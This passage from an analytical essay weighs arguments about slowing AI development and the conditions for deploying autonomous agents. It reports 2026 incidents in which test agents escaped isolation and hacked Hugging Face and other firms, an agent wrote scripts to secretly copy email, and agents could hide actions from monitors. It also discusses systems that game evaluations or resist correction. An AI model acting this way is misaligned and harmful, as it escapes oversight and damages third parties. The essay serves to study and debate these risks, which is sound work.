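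Large AI companies have mostly preferred to set conditions for themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. The company said it would test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and add stronger protections to any model that crossed a threshold. If the protections weren't ready, Anthropic would pause. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own policies. The weakness is that each company writes its own conditions, judges whether it has met them, and can change them. In February 2026 Anthropic changed its policy so that it no longer promises to pause when it has no significant lead over a competitor.

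Support is also growing for slowing the whole industry down so that safety research and public institutions can catch up. A company that slows down alone mostly loses customers to its rivals, so an industry-wide slowdown usually needs an agreement or a law.

Halting AI development resembles the strict precautionary principle, whereas slowing it down is easier to combine with a belief in steady correction, because it gives people more time to find their mistakes. But if superintelligence is like Nielsen's dominant recipes, and people could not recover from the first serious mistake, a techno-modernist has reason to side with MIRI.

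### Why there may be no second attempt

Engineers have often made technology safe by studying its failures. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air within three months of each other, killing 56 people. Investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside to imitate thousands of flights, until the metal cracked. Manufacturers then changed how they built aircraft. It was a terrible way to learn about metal fatigue, but it worked because there was wreckage to examine and engineers were still alive to examine it.

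Yudkowsky has argued for years that this won't work with superintelligence, and that developers will have to get alignment right on what he calls the "first critical try". Roughly, his reasoning is that developers can safely experiment on an AI system only while it is too weak to defeat them, or while they keep it somewhere it can do no harm. They most need to know how it will behave once it could defeat them, but they can't observe that without giving it the chance. If it then turns out to have the wrong goals, it has a reason to prevent correction, because a corrected system would no longer pursue those goals, and by assumption it is clever enough to succeed.

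Space engineers face a mild version of this problem. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program produced figures in imperial units and another read them as metric. Nobody could fly out and fix the orbiter, but NASA could at least send other probes.

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) takes three reasons to expect the first attempt at superintelligence to fail from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A very intelligent system need not have good goals. It is easier to give a machine a pointless goal, such as counting the digits of pi, than a valuable one, such as human flourishing. And almost any goal gives a system reasons to acquire resources, which people also need. McAleese adds that a beneficial superintelligence must be made both intelligent and safe, while a harmful one only has to be made intelligent, so a careless developer may win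 a race to build one.

The argument about pointless goals is weaker now, because language models learn from human writing and seem to understand fairly well what people mean by flourishing. But a system can understand a goal without having it, so developers still need to find out which goals it has.

Their tests may become less informative as systems become more capable. Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that a new system has dangerous goals. A safe system always passes their tests, and a dangerous one passes 30% of the time. If the system passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 0.06/0.86, or about 7%. Now suppose that a dangerous system can recognise a test and behave well for the duration, so that it passes 95% of the time. The same result then lowers the chance only to about 19%. (The figures are invented, but the effect is general.)

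Yudkowsky's argument is hard to fault if one grants that a system with bad goals can outwit everybody, but it is weaker on how the world gets to that point. If capabilities grow gradually and unevenly, people may see AI systems make many clumsy attempts to escape control before a competent one, and could learn from each as they did from the de Havilland Comet crashes. Yudkowsky's side can answer that companies will fix only the failures they notice, so the others will remain.

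### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against treating AI as an exception. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that people can remain in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, an interview published by Persuasion, Narayanan says that AI will still transform mental work as earlier technologies transformed physical work, but over decades, not months or years.

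This forecast depends on separating stages that people often conflate. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, people and businesses decide whether to adopt them, and industries slowly reorganise around them. Each stage has speed limits. Thomas Edison opened a power station in Manhattan in 1882, but American factories didn't gain much from electric motors until the 1920s. In the old factories, a single steam engine drove every machine through shafts and belts, so owners had to rearrange the whole building before separate motors helped much.

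Narayanan and Kapoor think superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is an incoherent idea. They expect people and organisations to stay in charge, with a growing share of human work going into controlling AI. They don't claim to know what comes after that, just as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have predicted computers.

For catastrophic risks they recommend resilience, which means making society better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, whoever causes it. Buterin's air filters would count. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, argues that restricting who may have powerful AI would be more onerous and less effective than building resilience. But it also warns that governments that neglect resilience may be left with no choice but to impose such restrictions.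 Resilience takes a lot of slow, ordinary policymaking, and politicians find it easier to justify rules for AI companies.

The two describe what they see as the median outcome and don't attach probabilities to the others. This limits how much policy can rest on their forecast, because unlikely outcomes can still justify precautions. A family may be quite sure its house won't burn down this year and still be right to insure it. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, also notes that their argument isn't a case against laws on AI's present harms, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

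### How the thesis fared in 2026

The economy has so far behaved much as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. In 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about the dangers, accepted their view of jobs. *AI as Normal Technology* reports that he noted average GDP growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation.

Capabilities have moved much faster. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has written about the gap between AI and slow political institutions, says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in only four years. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress,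 and Anthropic has an interest in the number because it sells a coding tool, but nobody could have made a similar claim in 2022.

These facts don't contradict the thesis, which was always that capability and adoption move at different speeds. But adoption is easiest for the groups that worry people most. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an attacker doesn't need to go through slow organisational adoption. An AI company doesn't seem to need to either, since it has the engineers, the computers and a strong incentive to use its own models for its own work. If a hospital takes ten years to buy new software, that delay doesn't protect anyone from a cyberattack or from a laboratory that automates its own research.

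People disagree about how close the laboratories are to doing that. According to Freedom Bunker, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September 2026 that the company was seeing "early signs" of AI improving itself. An August 2026 essay listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* argues, from only two case studies, that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

Agents are also less reliable than their average scores suggest. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Narayanan, Kapoor and a colleague proposed in February that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because it lags behind accuracy. An agent that fills nine in ten prescriptions correctly may do well on a test and still be useless to a pharmacy. Unreliability helps explain slow adoption, but it offers less protection against attackers, who can often keep trying until something works.

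Kapoor and Narayanan revised their view in September 2026, after hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are developing and testing a model, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as hacking, because they had played down its "jaggedness", the tendency to be very good at some tasks and poor at others.

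These are large concessions, because slow adoption offers little protection against something that goes wrong before a product exists. But Kapoor and Narayanan also claim that events have supported what they call the continuity hypothesis, which leads them to expect warning signs before great harm. Rogue agents caused a public outcry while they were still far from being able to do serious damage, and they were bad at hiding their traces. This is evidence against a sudden, unnoticed leap to uncontrollable AI, though slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the agents that people catch will tend to be the ones that are bad at hiding.

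The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* suggests that the thesis is popular mainly because people want it to be true, a wish its author admits to sharing. That may well be so, but it isn't a reason to reject the thesis, just as people's attraction to predictions of doom isn't a reason to reject warnings.

### Is the disagreement about facts?

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the four claims of techno-modernism without changing their minds about AI, and so could Yudkowsky and Soares. Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism, expect large benefits from AI, and want institutions to shape it. Yudkowsky and Soares also reject determinism, since they think people can decide to stop developing AI, and they do not object to most other technology.

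Many people fall in between. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks America succeeded with computers and the internet by leaving them largely unregulated. But he argues that "AI really is different" in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, which he wrote after Anthropic withheld a model because of its hacking abilities. He opposes nationalising the AI companies, and he opposes a licensing agency because it would concentrate too much power. He would rather have private organisations do much of the checking of safety claims.

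These people differ mainly in what they expect to happen. They disagree about whether capabilities will jump, whether a system's goals will differ badly from what its makers intended, and whether anyone would notice in time. These are questions of fact, even if nobody can answer them yet.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, doubt that the facts about AI explain much of the dispute. They examined the prior question of whether human-level AI would transform society at all, and traced people's answers to their philosophies of technological change. People differ on whether minds can exist outside biology, how far ahead they are willing to forecast, and whether they expect progress to accelerate or level off. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal production, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.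 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI and who fears that it could be catastrophic, has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to mood, and described himself as "mildly depressed".

Fisher and Severini are probably right about where many people's views come from, and this helps explain why one incident can seem to confirm opposite theories. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) likewise observe in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. But a philosophy of technological change still leads people to expect some things and not others. Events have counted against Adams's forecast, and they led Kapoor and Narayanan to change their minds in September.

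Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed about the facts. People differ over who should bear the burden of proof and how much risk a company may impose on those who never consented to it. They also differ over how to weigh the people who would die while waiting for AI against the risk of human extinction.

### What a year's delay costs

About 60 million people die each year, and about 8.2 billion are alive. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent half of all deaths, which is very generous. Delaying it by a year then costs 30 million lives. If the extra year also lowers the probability of human extinction by Δ, it saves Δ × 8.2 billion of the people now alive on average. The two are equal when

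Δ = 30 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.0037,

or about 0.37 percentage points. If a year of safety work would reduce the risk from 10% to 9.5%, the delay saves more lives than it costs. If it would only reduce the risk to 9.8%, Andreessen is right and the delay kills people.

The threshold moves a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Fall in extinction risk needed to break even (percentage points) |
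|---|---|
| AI prevents half of all deaths | 0.37 |
| AI prevents all deaths | 0.73 |
| AI prevents one death in ten | 0.07 |
| Half of all deaths, but a year's delay postpones the benefits by only six months | 0.18 |
| Half of all deaths, counting 15 years of life for each person saved and 40 for each person alive | 0.14 |
| Half of all deaths, and 100 billion future people also count | 0.03 |

The six-month case follows from slow adoption. If hospitals and drug trials are the bottleneck, delaying a better model by a year may delay the cures by much less than a year. The case that counts years of life is different because most people who die are old, while extinction would also kill the young. But if AI could cure ageing, the old and the young would both lose very long lives, and the threshold would return to about 0.37.

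It is much harder to say how far a year's delay would reduce the risk. McAleese guessed in 2022 that a superintelligence built at that time would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. That is nearly three times the break-even figure, so a year's delay would still break even if alignment took about 137 years to solve at a steady pace, instead of the 50 he assumed. But he calls his estimates very uncertain and didn't derive the one point from any measurement, so the margin isn't very reassuring.

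McAleese also separates risks that accumulate from those that come all at once. An asteroid could strike in any year, so the total risk grows the longer people wait. The danger from a superintelligence comes mostly when it is created, and waiting may reduce that danger. But a superintelligence that did what people wanted might protect them from other dangers, and a delay postpones that protection.

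Natural disasters make a tiny difference, about 0.0001 percentage points a year, but dangers that people create matter more. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other human-made threats apart from AI add up to roughly 9% over a century, or 0.09 points a year. If a well-behaved superintelligence would remove all of that risk, the break-even point rises from 0.37 to about 0.46.

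Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object to this exercise. In 2024 they argued that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy, because they make speculation look like measurement. That criticism is fair for the figure of one point a year, but it applies less to the break-even figure, which only shows how much a supporter of delay has to believe.

Counting the 100 billion future people in the table, fewer than have already lived, lowers the threshold to about a thirteenth of what it is without them. In a 2003 essay, *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom considered the vastly larger number who could live if humanity settled space. He concluded that, for a utilitarian, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

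On that view, almost any delay that helps at all is justified, and results like this made Ngo distrust such calculations. People who don't think it is a loss when someone never exists can stay close to 0.37. Delay also isn't always better for future generations. If waiting let a dictatorship build superintelligence first and rule permanently, or if a temporary ban ended progress for good, they might lose nearly as much as through extinction.

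### Supporters who want a slower pace

Amodei has personal reasons to dislike delay. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Yet in September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. It links to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July that also called for a slower pace.

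His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was the attack on Hugging Face. Based on that attack, he thought a similar swarm of agents, more capable but no better aligned, could take over the internet within six to twelve months using a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI development, and that governments seek a global agreement.

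Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when the signatories of a famous open letter asked for one, because the models of the time were too simple to teach researchers much about controlling powerful AI. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. If timing matters this much, McAleese's steady one point a year is the wrong model, and a delay is most useful when the systems are advanced enough to study but not yet able to escape control. By the simple calculation above, a two-year delay would need to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.73 points. Amodei gives no figure of his own.

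Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for the plan. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed all of it. President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

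Dave Karpf, who has long criticised the manifestos of technology executives, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that the industry shouldn't police itself, and that Anthropic was winning the race it complained about while preparing to sell shares to the public. In a summary of the piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei's comparison with banking fails because bank supervisors are effective only when a government can impose serious penalties.

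In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) asks for laws rather than voluntary promises, but he considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable". He rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. That is very close to the techno-modernist view.

Under Amodei's proposals, regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The wait is meant to keep people involved when AI improves AI. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait and has postponed the main training of its next model by at least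 six weeks.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei worries at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who would control it. He also expects regulatory capture that would disadvantage newcomers. His first objection is essentially Beff's argument about corruption at the top, and it deserves an answer, perhaps courts and narrow legal powers. The second is weaker, since the proposed rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

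Mowshowitz criticizes Amodei from a safety-focused position. He agrees with much of the proposed law, but complains that Amodei asserts that careful companies can build AI safely without explaining why he believes it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz writes that Amodei should also say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. The answer would distinguish people who reject a pause because they think it can't work from those who would reject it even if it could. Mowshowitz adds that the new evaluators don't have an employee's full access, partly because companies want to protect their secrets.

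*Страх от загуба на контрол*, a report on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both kept releasing frontier models after September, saying they meant to moderate the pace, not stop. Amodei calls his six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Because they are so close, a rival can also fill much of the gap the delay leaves. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

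## What does it imply for deploying autonomous AI?

The four claims favour deploying AI agents where people can measure their failures and undo the damage, and holding them back elsewhere until people can. This is an inference, since no author draws a deployment policy from the claims. It also assumes that people have a choice, which the founders of Mechanize deny.

### Agents that replace workers, or tools that assist them

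Tamay Besiroglu, who had co-founded the research organisation Epoch AI, announced Mechanize in April 2025 and said its aim was the "full automation of all work". Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that many people online were appalled. That October, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) set out the theory behind the company in *The future of AI is already written*. They call the choice between agents that replace workers and tools that assist them a "false choice", arguing that the agents will prevail whatever anyone decides.

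A vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm helps someone clean a room, but a person still has to be in every room. Autonomous robots remove that limit, so a thousand of them can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. The same reasoning applies to almost any job. People's time limits how much they can produce with tools, but the number of autonomous agents can grow as fast as someone can make them.

The essay's evidence for inevitability is that people have repeatedly developed the same technologies independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886 without knowing of each other. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone on the same day in 1876 that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical design. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, he found irrigation, dyed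 cotton, currency, tax officials and cities on a grid, in a civilisation that had developed apart from his own for more than 10,000 years.

Barnett and his co-founders therefore compare civilisation to a stream that eventually reaches the valley floor, whatever barriers people put in its way. They argue that the technologies that seem to have been stopped either had substitutes or would be slow to bring benefits. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas also produce electricity, but nothing else does what nuclear weapons do, so states built them despite international efforts to stop them. Human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, and it has been feasible for only about a generation. AI that can do every job would give a quick and enormous advantage, so they expect no country to forgo it for long. They also think nobody should want to forgo it, because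 full automation could bring medical cures and an unprecedented burst of invention.

The simultaneous inventions show that individual inventors are replaceable, but not that societies are powerless. Bell and Gray lived in the same country, under the same patent law, and both were trying to send more messages down a telegraph wire because telegraph companies would pay well for it. Similar incentives produced similar inventions, and governments can change incentives, as Germany did with solar panels.

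### Two replies to Mechanize

Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* compares the theory to John Calvin's doctrine that God has already decided who will be saved. Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport, and that the Romans made concrete so durable that nobody could reproduce it for nearly two thousand years. Civilisations often converge on the same technologies, but they also leave useful ones undeveloped for centuries.

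Drago also points out that the essay's claim narrows from technologies in general, which supposedly appear almost by themselves once the conditions are right, to those that offer an overwhelming advantage. If we judge whether an advantage is overwhelming by whether people develop the technology, no example could refute the theory. He adds that the essay ends with a job advertisement, though a company that really believed its cause inevitable wouldn't need to recruit for it. This argument is weaker, since someone can believe an event is certain and still want it to happen sooner.

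Drago's alternative is to make AI that assists workers good enough to compete with AI that replaces them. People whose jobs are at risk would pay a great deal for tools that kept them employable, and those tools would get better and cheaper with use, as solar panels did. But demand would disappear once enough ordinary people had lost their incomes, so Drago wants the effort to start now. He co-founded a company, Workshop Labs, that is building AI of this kind, so both sides of this dispute have a commercial interest in their position.

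Chess gives some support to Mechanize's long-run view. For some years after computers beat the world champion, a person working with a computer could outplay the computer alone, but eventually the person stopped adding anything. Drago's case for assistance also relied partly on how poor agents were in 2025, when even optimistic forecasts described them as "stumbling", and agents have improved a lot since. But most jobs, unlike chess, have no fixed rule for what counts as success, so someone has to decide, and that may keep people useful for longer.

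Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects that Mechanize treats humanity's present lack of coordination as permanent. Humanity barely acts like a single agent today, but people could build better ways to make decisions together, perhaps with AI's help. He sees a race between people building these and people making human labour worthless. He also suspects that people who have staked their careers on automation will struggle to see any alternative. That may be true, but it also applies to critics with careers in AI safety, and it doesn't settle who is right.

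Even if Mechanize is right about where AI development will end up, that isn't a reason to hurry. Its founders concede that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible", which is all that conditions on deployment require. A few years' delay can determine whether defences exist when a dangerous system arrives. The case for speed therefore depends on the benefits outweighing the risks, a claim the essay discusses only briefly at the end.

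### Five conditions for deployment

Most of what techno-modernism implies for deploying autonomous AI follows from its claim that people can meet technology's dangers with knowledge, engineering and institutions. People can correct a harm only if they notice it while they can still undo it. That suggests releasing agents in steps, measuring their reliability, starting with reversible actions, having outsiders check the results, and making companies liable for damage. Different authors support several of these measures, but combining them and attributing them to techno-modernism is an inference.

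Releasing in steps means letting an agent do a few kinds of task for a few users, then adding more tasks and users if the results are good. If an agent causes an average of one disaster per million tasks, a trial of 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of including one, compared with 63% for a release that covers a million tasks.

A clean trial proves less than it seems to, however. If an agent completes *n* tasks without a failure, the testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about

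3 / *n*,

because at that rate a run of *n* successes would happen only 5% of the time. After 300 clean tasks they can rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100. To rule out a rate above one in a million, they need 3 million clean tasks. And if the true rate is one in a million, a trial of that length with real consequences would have a 95% chance of causing at least one disaster. Testers can try to avoid this by isolating the agent from the outside world, which works if the isolation holds and the agent behaves the same way inside it.

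Measuring reliability therefore works for ordinary mistakes, which are common enough to count. For rare disasters, limiting what the agent can do is more useful. For example, it can draft a payment for a person to send, or move files to a folder where they stay for a month before anyone deletes them. These limits reduce the damage from a failure even if nobody knows how likely the failure is, so reversibility is probably the most valuable of the five conditions.

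Independent checks matter because a company that sells an agent has reasons to judge its results favorably, but outsiders need access to do useful checks. OpenAI is letting METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and several other groups examine its internal systems. According to Inc. Russia, one of them, Apollo Research, can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or intellectual property.

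Liability gives people who suffer harm some power over those who cause it, which the people harmed by leaded petrol lacked. Buterin and Amodei both want it for AI. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei would keep companies liable under existing civil law if they failed to take proper care, even if they obeyed every AI rule.

Some American banks already apply conditions like these to their own agents. After the attack on Hugging Face, they gave agents narrower permissions, separated them from critical systems and limited how long they could work, according to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). One source told Reuters that banks also need to record what each agent did and whether a person approved it. No bank has had such an incident so far, but none had one before the controls either,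 so this is little evidence of how well the controls work. The banks have shown that a business can adopt such limits and keep using agents, as all the major American banks do.

### What a human review is worth

Suppose an agent does a task that earns $50, such as settling an insurance claim, and its ordinary failures cost an average of $20 per task, leaving a net gain of $30. (These figures are invented.) Having a person review each result before it takes effect costs $15 and catches 90% of the ordinary failures, which reduces their average cost to $2. The net gain is then $50 − $15 − $2 = $33, only $3 more than without review.

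If the task also carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $100 million loss, that risk costs an average of $100 per task, twice what the task earns. Without review, the average result falls from a $30 gain to a $70 loss. If review also stops 90% of these disasters, their average cost falls to $10 and the task gains $23. If it stops only half, their average cost is $50 and the task loses $17. The task is worth doing only if review stops at least 67% of the disasters.

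| Size of the possible disaster | No review | Review stops 90% of disasters | Review stops half of disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30 | $33 | $33 |
| $100 million | −$70 | $23 | −$17 |
| $1 million | $29 | $32.90 | $32.50 |

The case with a $1 million disaster could represent the same agent with narrower permissions. Limiting the damage makes the task worth doing with or without the review, so the reviewer's skill at spotting disasters no longer matters much. In practice, narrower permissions would also make the agent less useful, but the task could lose a good part of the $50 and still be worth doing.

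Effective accelerationists would mainly dispute the one-in-a-million chance. At one in 100 million, the disaster costs an average of $1 per task. The review is still slightly worthwhile because it catches ordinary failures, so anyone who wants to drop it would also have to argue that it costs more than $15. If it costs $25 including the delay, the task makes an average of $29 without the review and about $23 with it.

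Barnett and his co-founders have reason to doubt that the price of reviewing would stay at $15. If agents do ten times as many tasks, companies need ten times as many reviewers, and people become the bottleneck again. Another AI could do the reviewing for a few cents, but it might miss the same mistakes as the agent.

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably question both the $20 and the $100 million figures. Unreliable agents would make ordinary failures cost more, and a more resilient society would make the worst outcomes cost less.

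Someone who shares MIRI's fears would reject the assumption that a review which catches 90% of mistakes also stops 90% of disasters, because an agent with dangerous goals would have a reason to hide its plans, whereas agents don't usually hide arithmetic errors. They would also say that $100 million is far too low. If the disaster is human extinction, and each of 8.2 billion lives counts as only $1 million, the chance per task has to be below about four in a quadrillion to keep the average loss under $30. Nobody could measure a probability that small. An accelerationist can fairly reply that nobody could show that a spreadsheet meets this standard either, so anyone making the argument needs a specific reason to think that an agent might cause extinction.

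The expected return also differs between the company and society. Suppose the company would go bankrupt after losing $10 million. It can ignore the other $90 million of a disaster's cost, so its expected loss is $10 per task instead of $100. With a review that stops half the disasters, the company makes $33 − $5 = $28 per task, while society as a whole loses $50 − $33 = $17. Liability alone doesn't close this gap, because the company can't pay more than it has. Compulsory insurance might, since an insurer that had to cover the full $100 million would have good reason to scrutinize the review.

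### Agents that escaped their tests in 2026

The best-documented failures of agents in 2026 happened before the systems reached customers. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability got past the controls meant to isolate them and attacked Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers and gained full control of one, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. They also exposed some private data, though OpenAI said that customer data and services were unaffected.

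California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later said the attack involved about 700 agents and 17,600 hostile actions, according to Volný's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, a Czech news report. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI detected unusual activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. The company said the agents' actions were an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test.

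Other companies then found similar cases. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations. In August, Meta reported that its Muse model had hacked another company during a badly configured test. In September, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

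If each of Anthropic's three break-ins came from a separate run, the rate was about one in 47,000, some twenty times the rate in the insurance example. But these runs tested hacking, and an agent that settles claims should be much less likely to attack anyone. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports a far higher rate from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The Institute's agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. Such rates depend heavily on what the testers ask for and allow, so neither is an estimate for agents in ordinary use.

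OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. On 18 November it also disclosed a near miss, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. According to Hindustan Times' *Significant loss of control*, OpenAI thinks the agent's behaviour may have resulted from safety training meant to help models resist malicious instructions, but it isn't sure.

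Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times and misled the public about its safety measures, according to *OpenAI lost control of AI agents over 80 times, California alleges* (Arntz, 2026). Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change how it tests models. OpenAI replies that it has published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singles out one company for an industry-wide problem. The allegations are still unproven. The case is an early test of whether existing law can hold an AI company responsible for what its agents do, though it began only after the alleged damage had occurred.

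### The training pauses

OpenAI has paused the training of its most capable models twice. The first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, as Heath (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The second began in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI announced the second pause hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching US government websites. In one case, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

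The September pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments, and some succeeded by finding previously unknown flaws. The company says it fixed the flaws, and it resumed training on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It told the public three weeks later.

Eleven days is not long, but the work found real weaknesses, and so did outside reviewers. In October, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. They had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting the safeguards on its products, but the reviewers hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training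 after security overhaul* (2026).

At the start of December, OpenAI was training its most capable models again, while Anthropic was still waiting. Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model until January at the earliest and has stopped releasing new frontier models to the public until it gets better at detecting misuse. It has also postponed the full use of one frontier model inside the company, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), and says it has fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) cited such transfers as a reason to see the measures as more than a delay.

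Both companies chose when to stop, and each decides when to resume. OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). These conditions give a company good reason to keep its pauses short.

### Do agents make people more productive?

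The $50 in the insurance example matters as much as the risk, and the evidence for real gains is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support workers and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve about 15% more problems per hour. The least experienced workers gained most. The assistant suggested replies and a person decided whether to send them, so the study is evidence for AI tools rather than autonomous AI.

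Programmers have used systems that are closer to agents. In 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks on software they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. With AI they took 19% longer, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The study was small, and the models of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, but it still shows that people can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them, which is another reason to measure its effect.

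By November 2026, however, METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to UNN. Anthropic's engineers are unusually good at using AI, and they can often test code quickly and discard it if it fails, which a hospital or a court can't do with its decisions. The result therefore probably shows what agents can do under the best conditions, and other employers should expect less.

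Investors seem to expect large gains anyway. When Amodei wrote on 30 November that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own, shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day's trading, according to Mynavi News. The fall reflects people's fears or hopes and doesn't measure actual gains.

Most of the gains measured so far come from work in which a person or a test checks the results. Mechanize's argument is about how much agents would produce if nobody checked, which these measurements don't show.

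### How each camp reads the year

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about uncontrollable AI, says that "significant loss of control events" are already happening and worries that the next ones could occur in financial markets. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, according to Hindustan Times. The July attack fits part of this definition because the controls failed to constrain the agents. But OpenAI didn't notice the attack while it was happening, so this was not a failed attempt to stop them.

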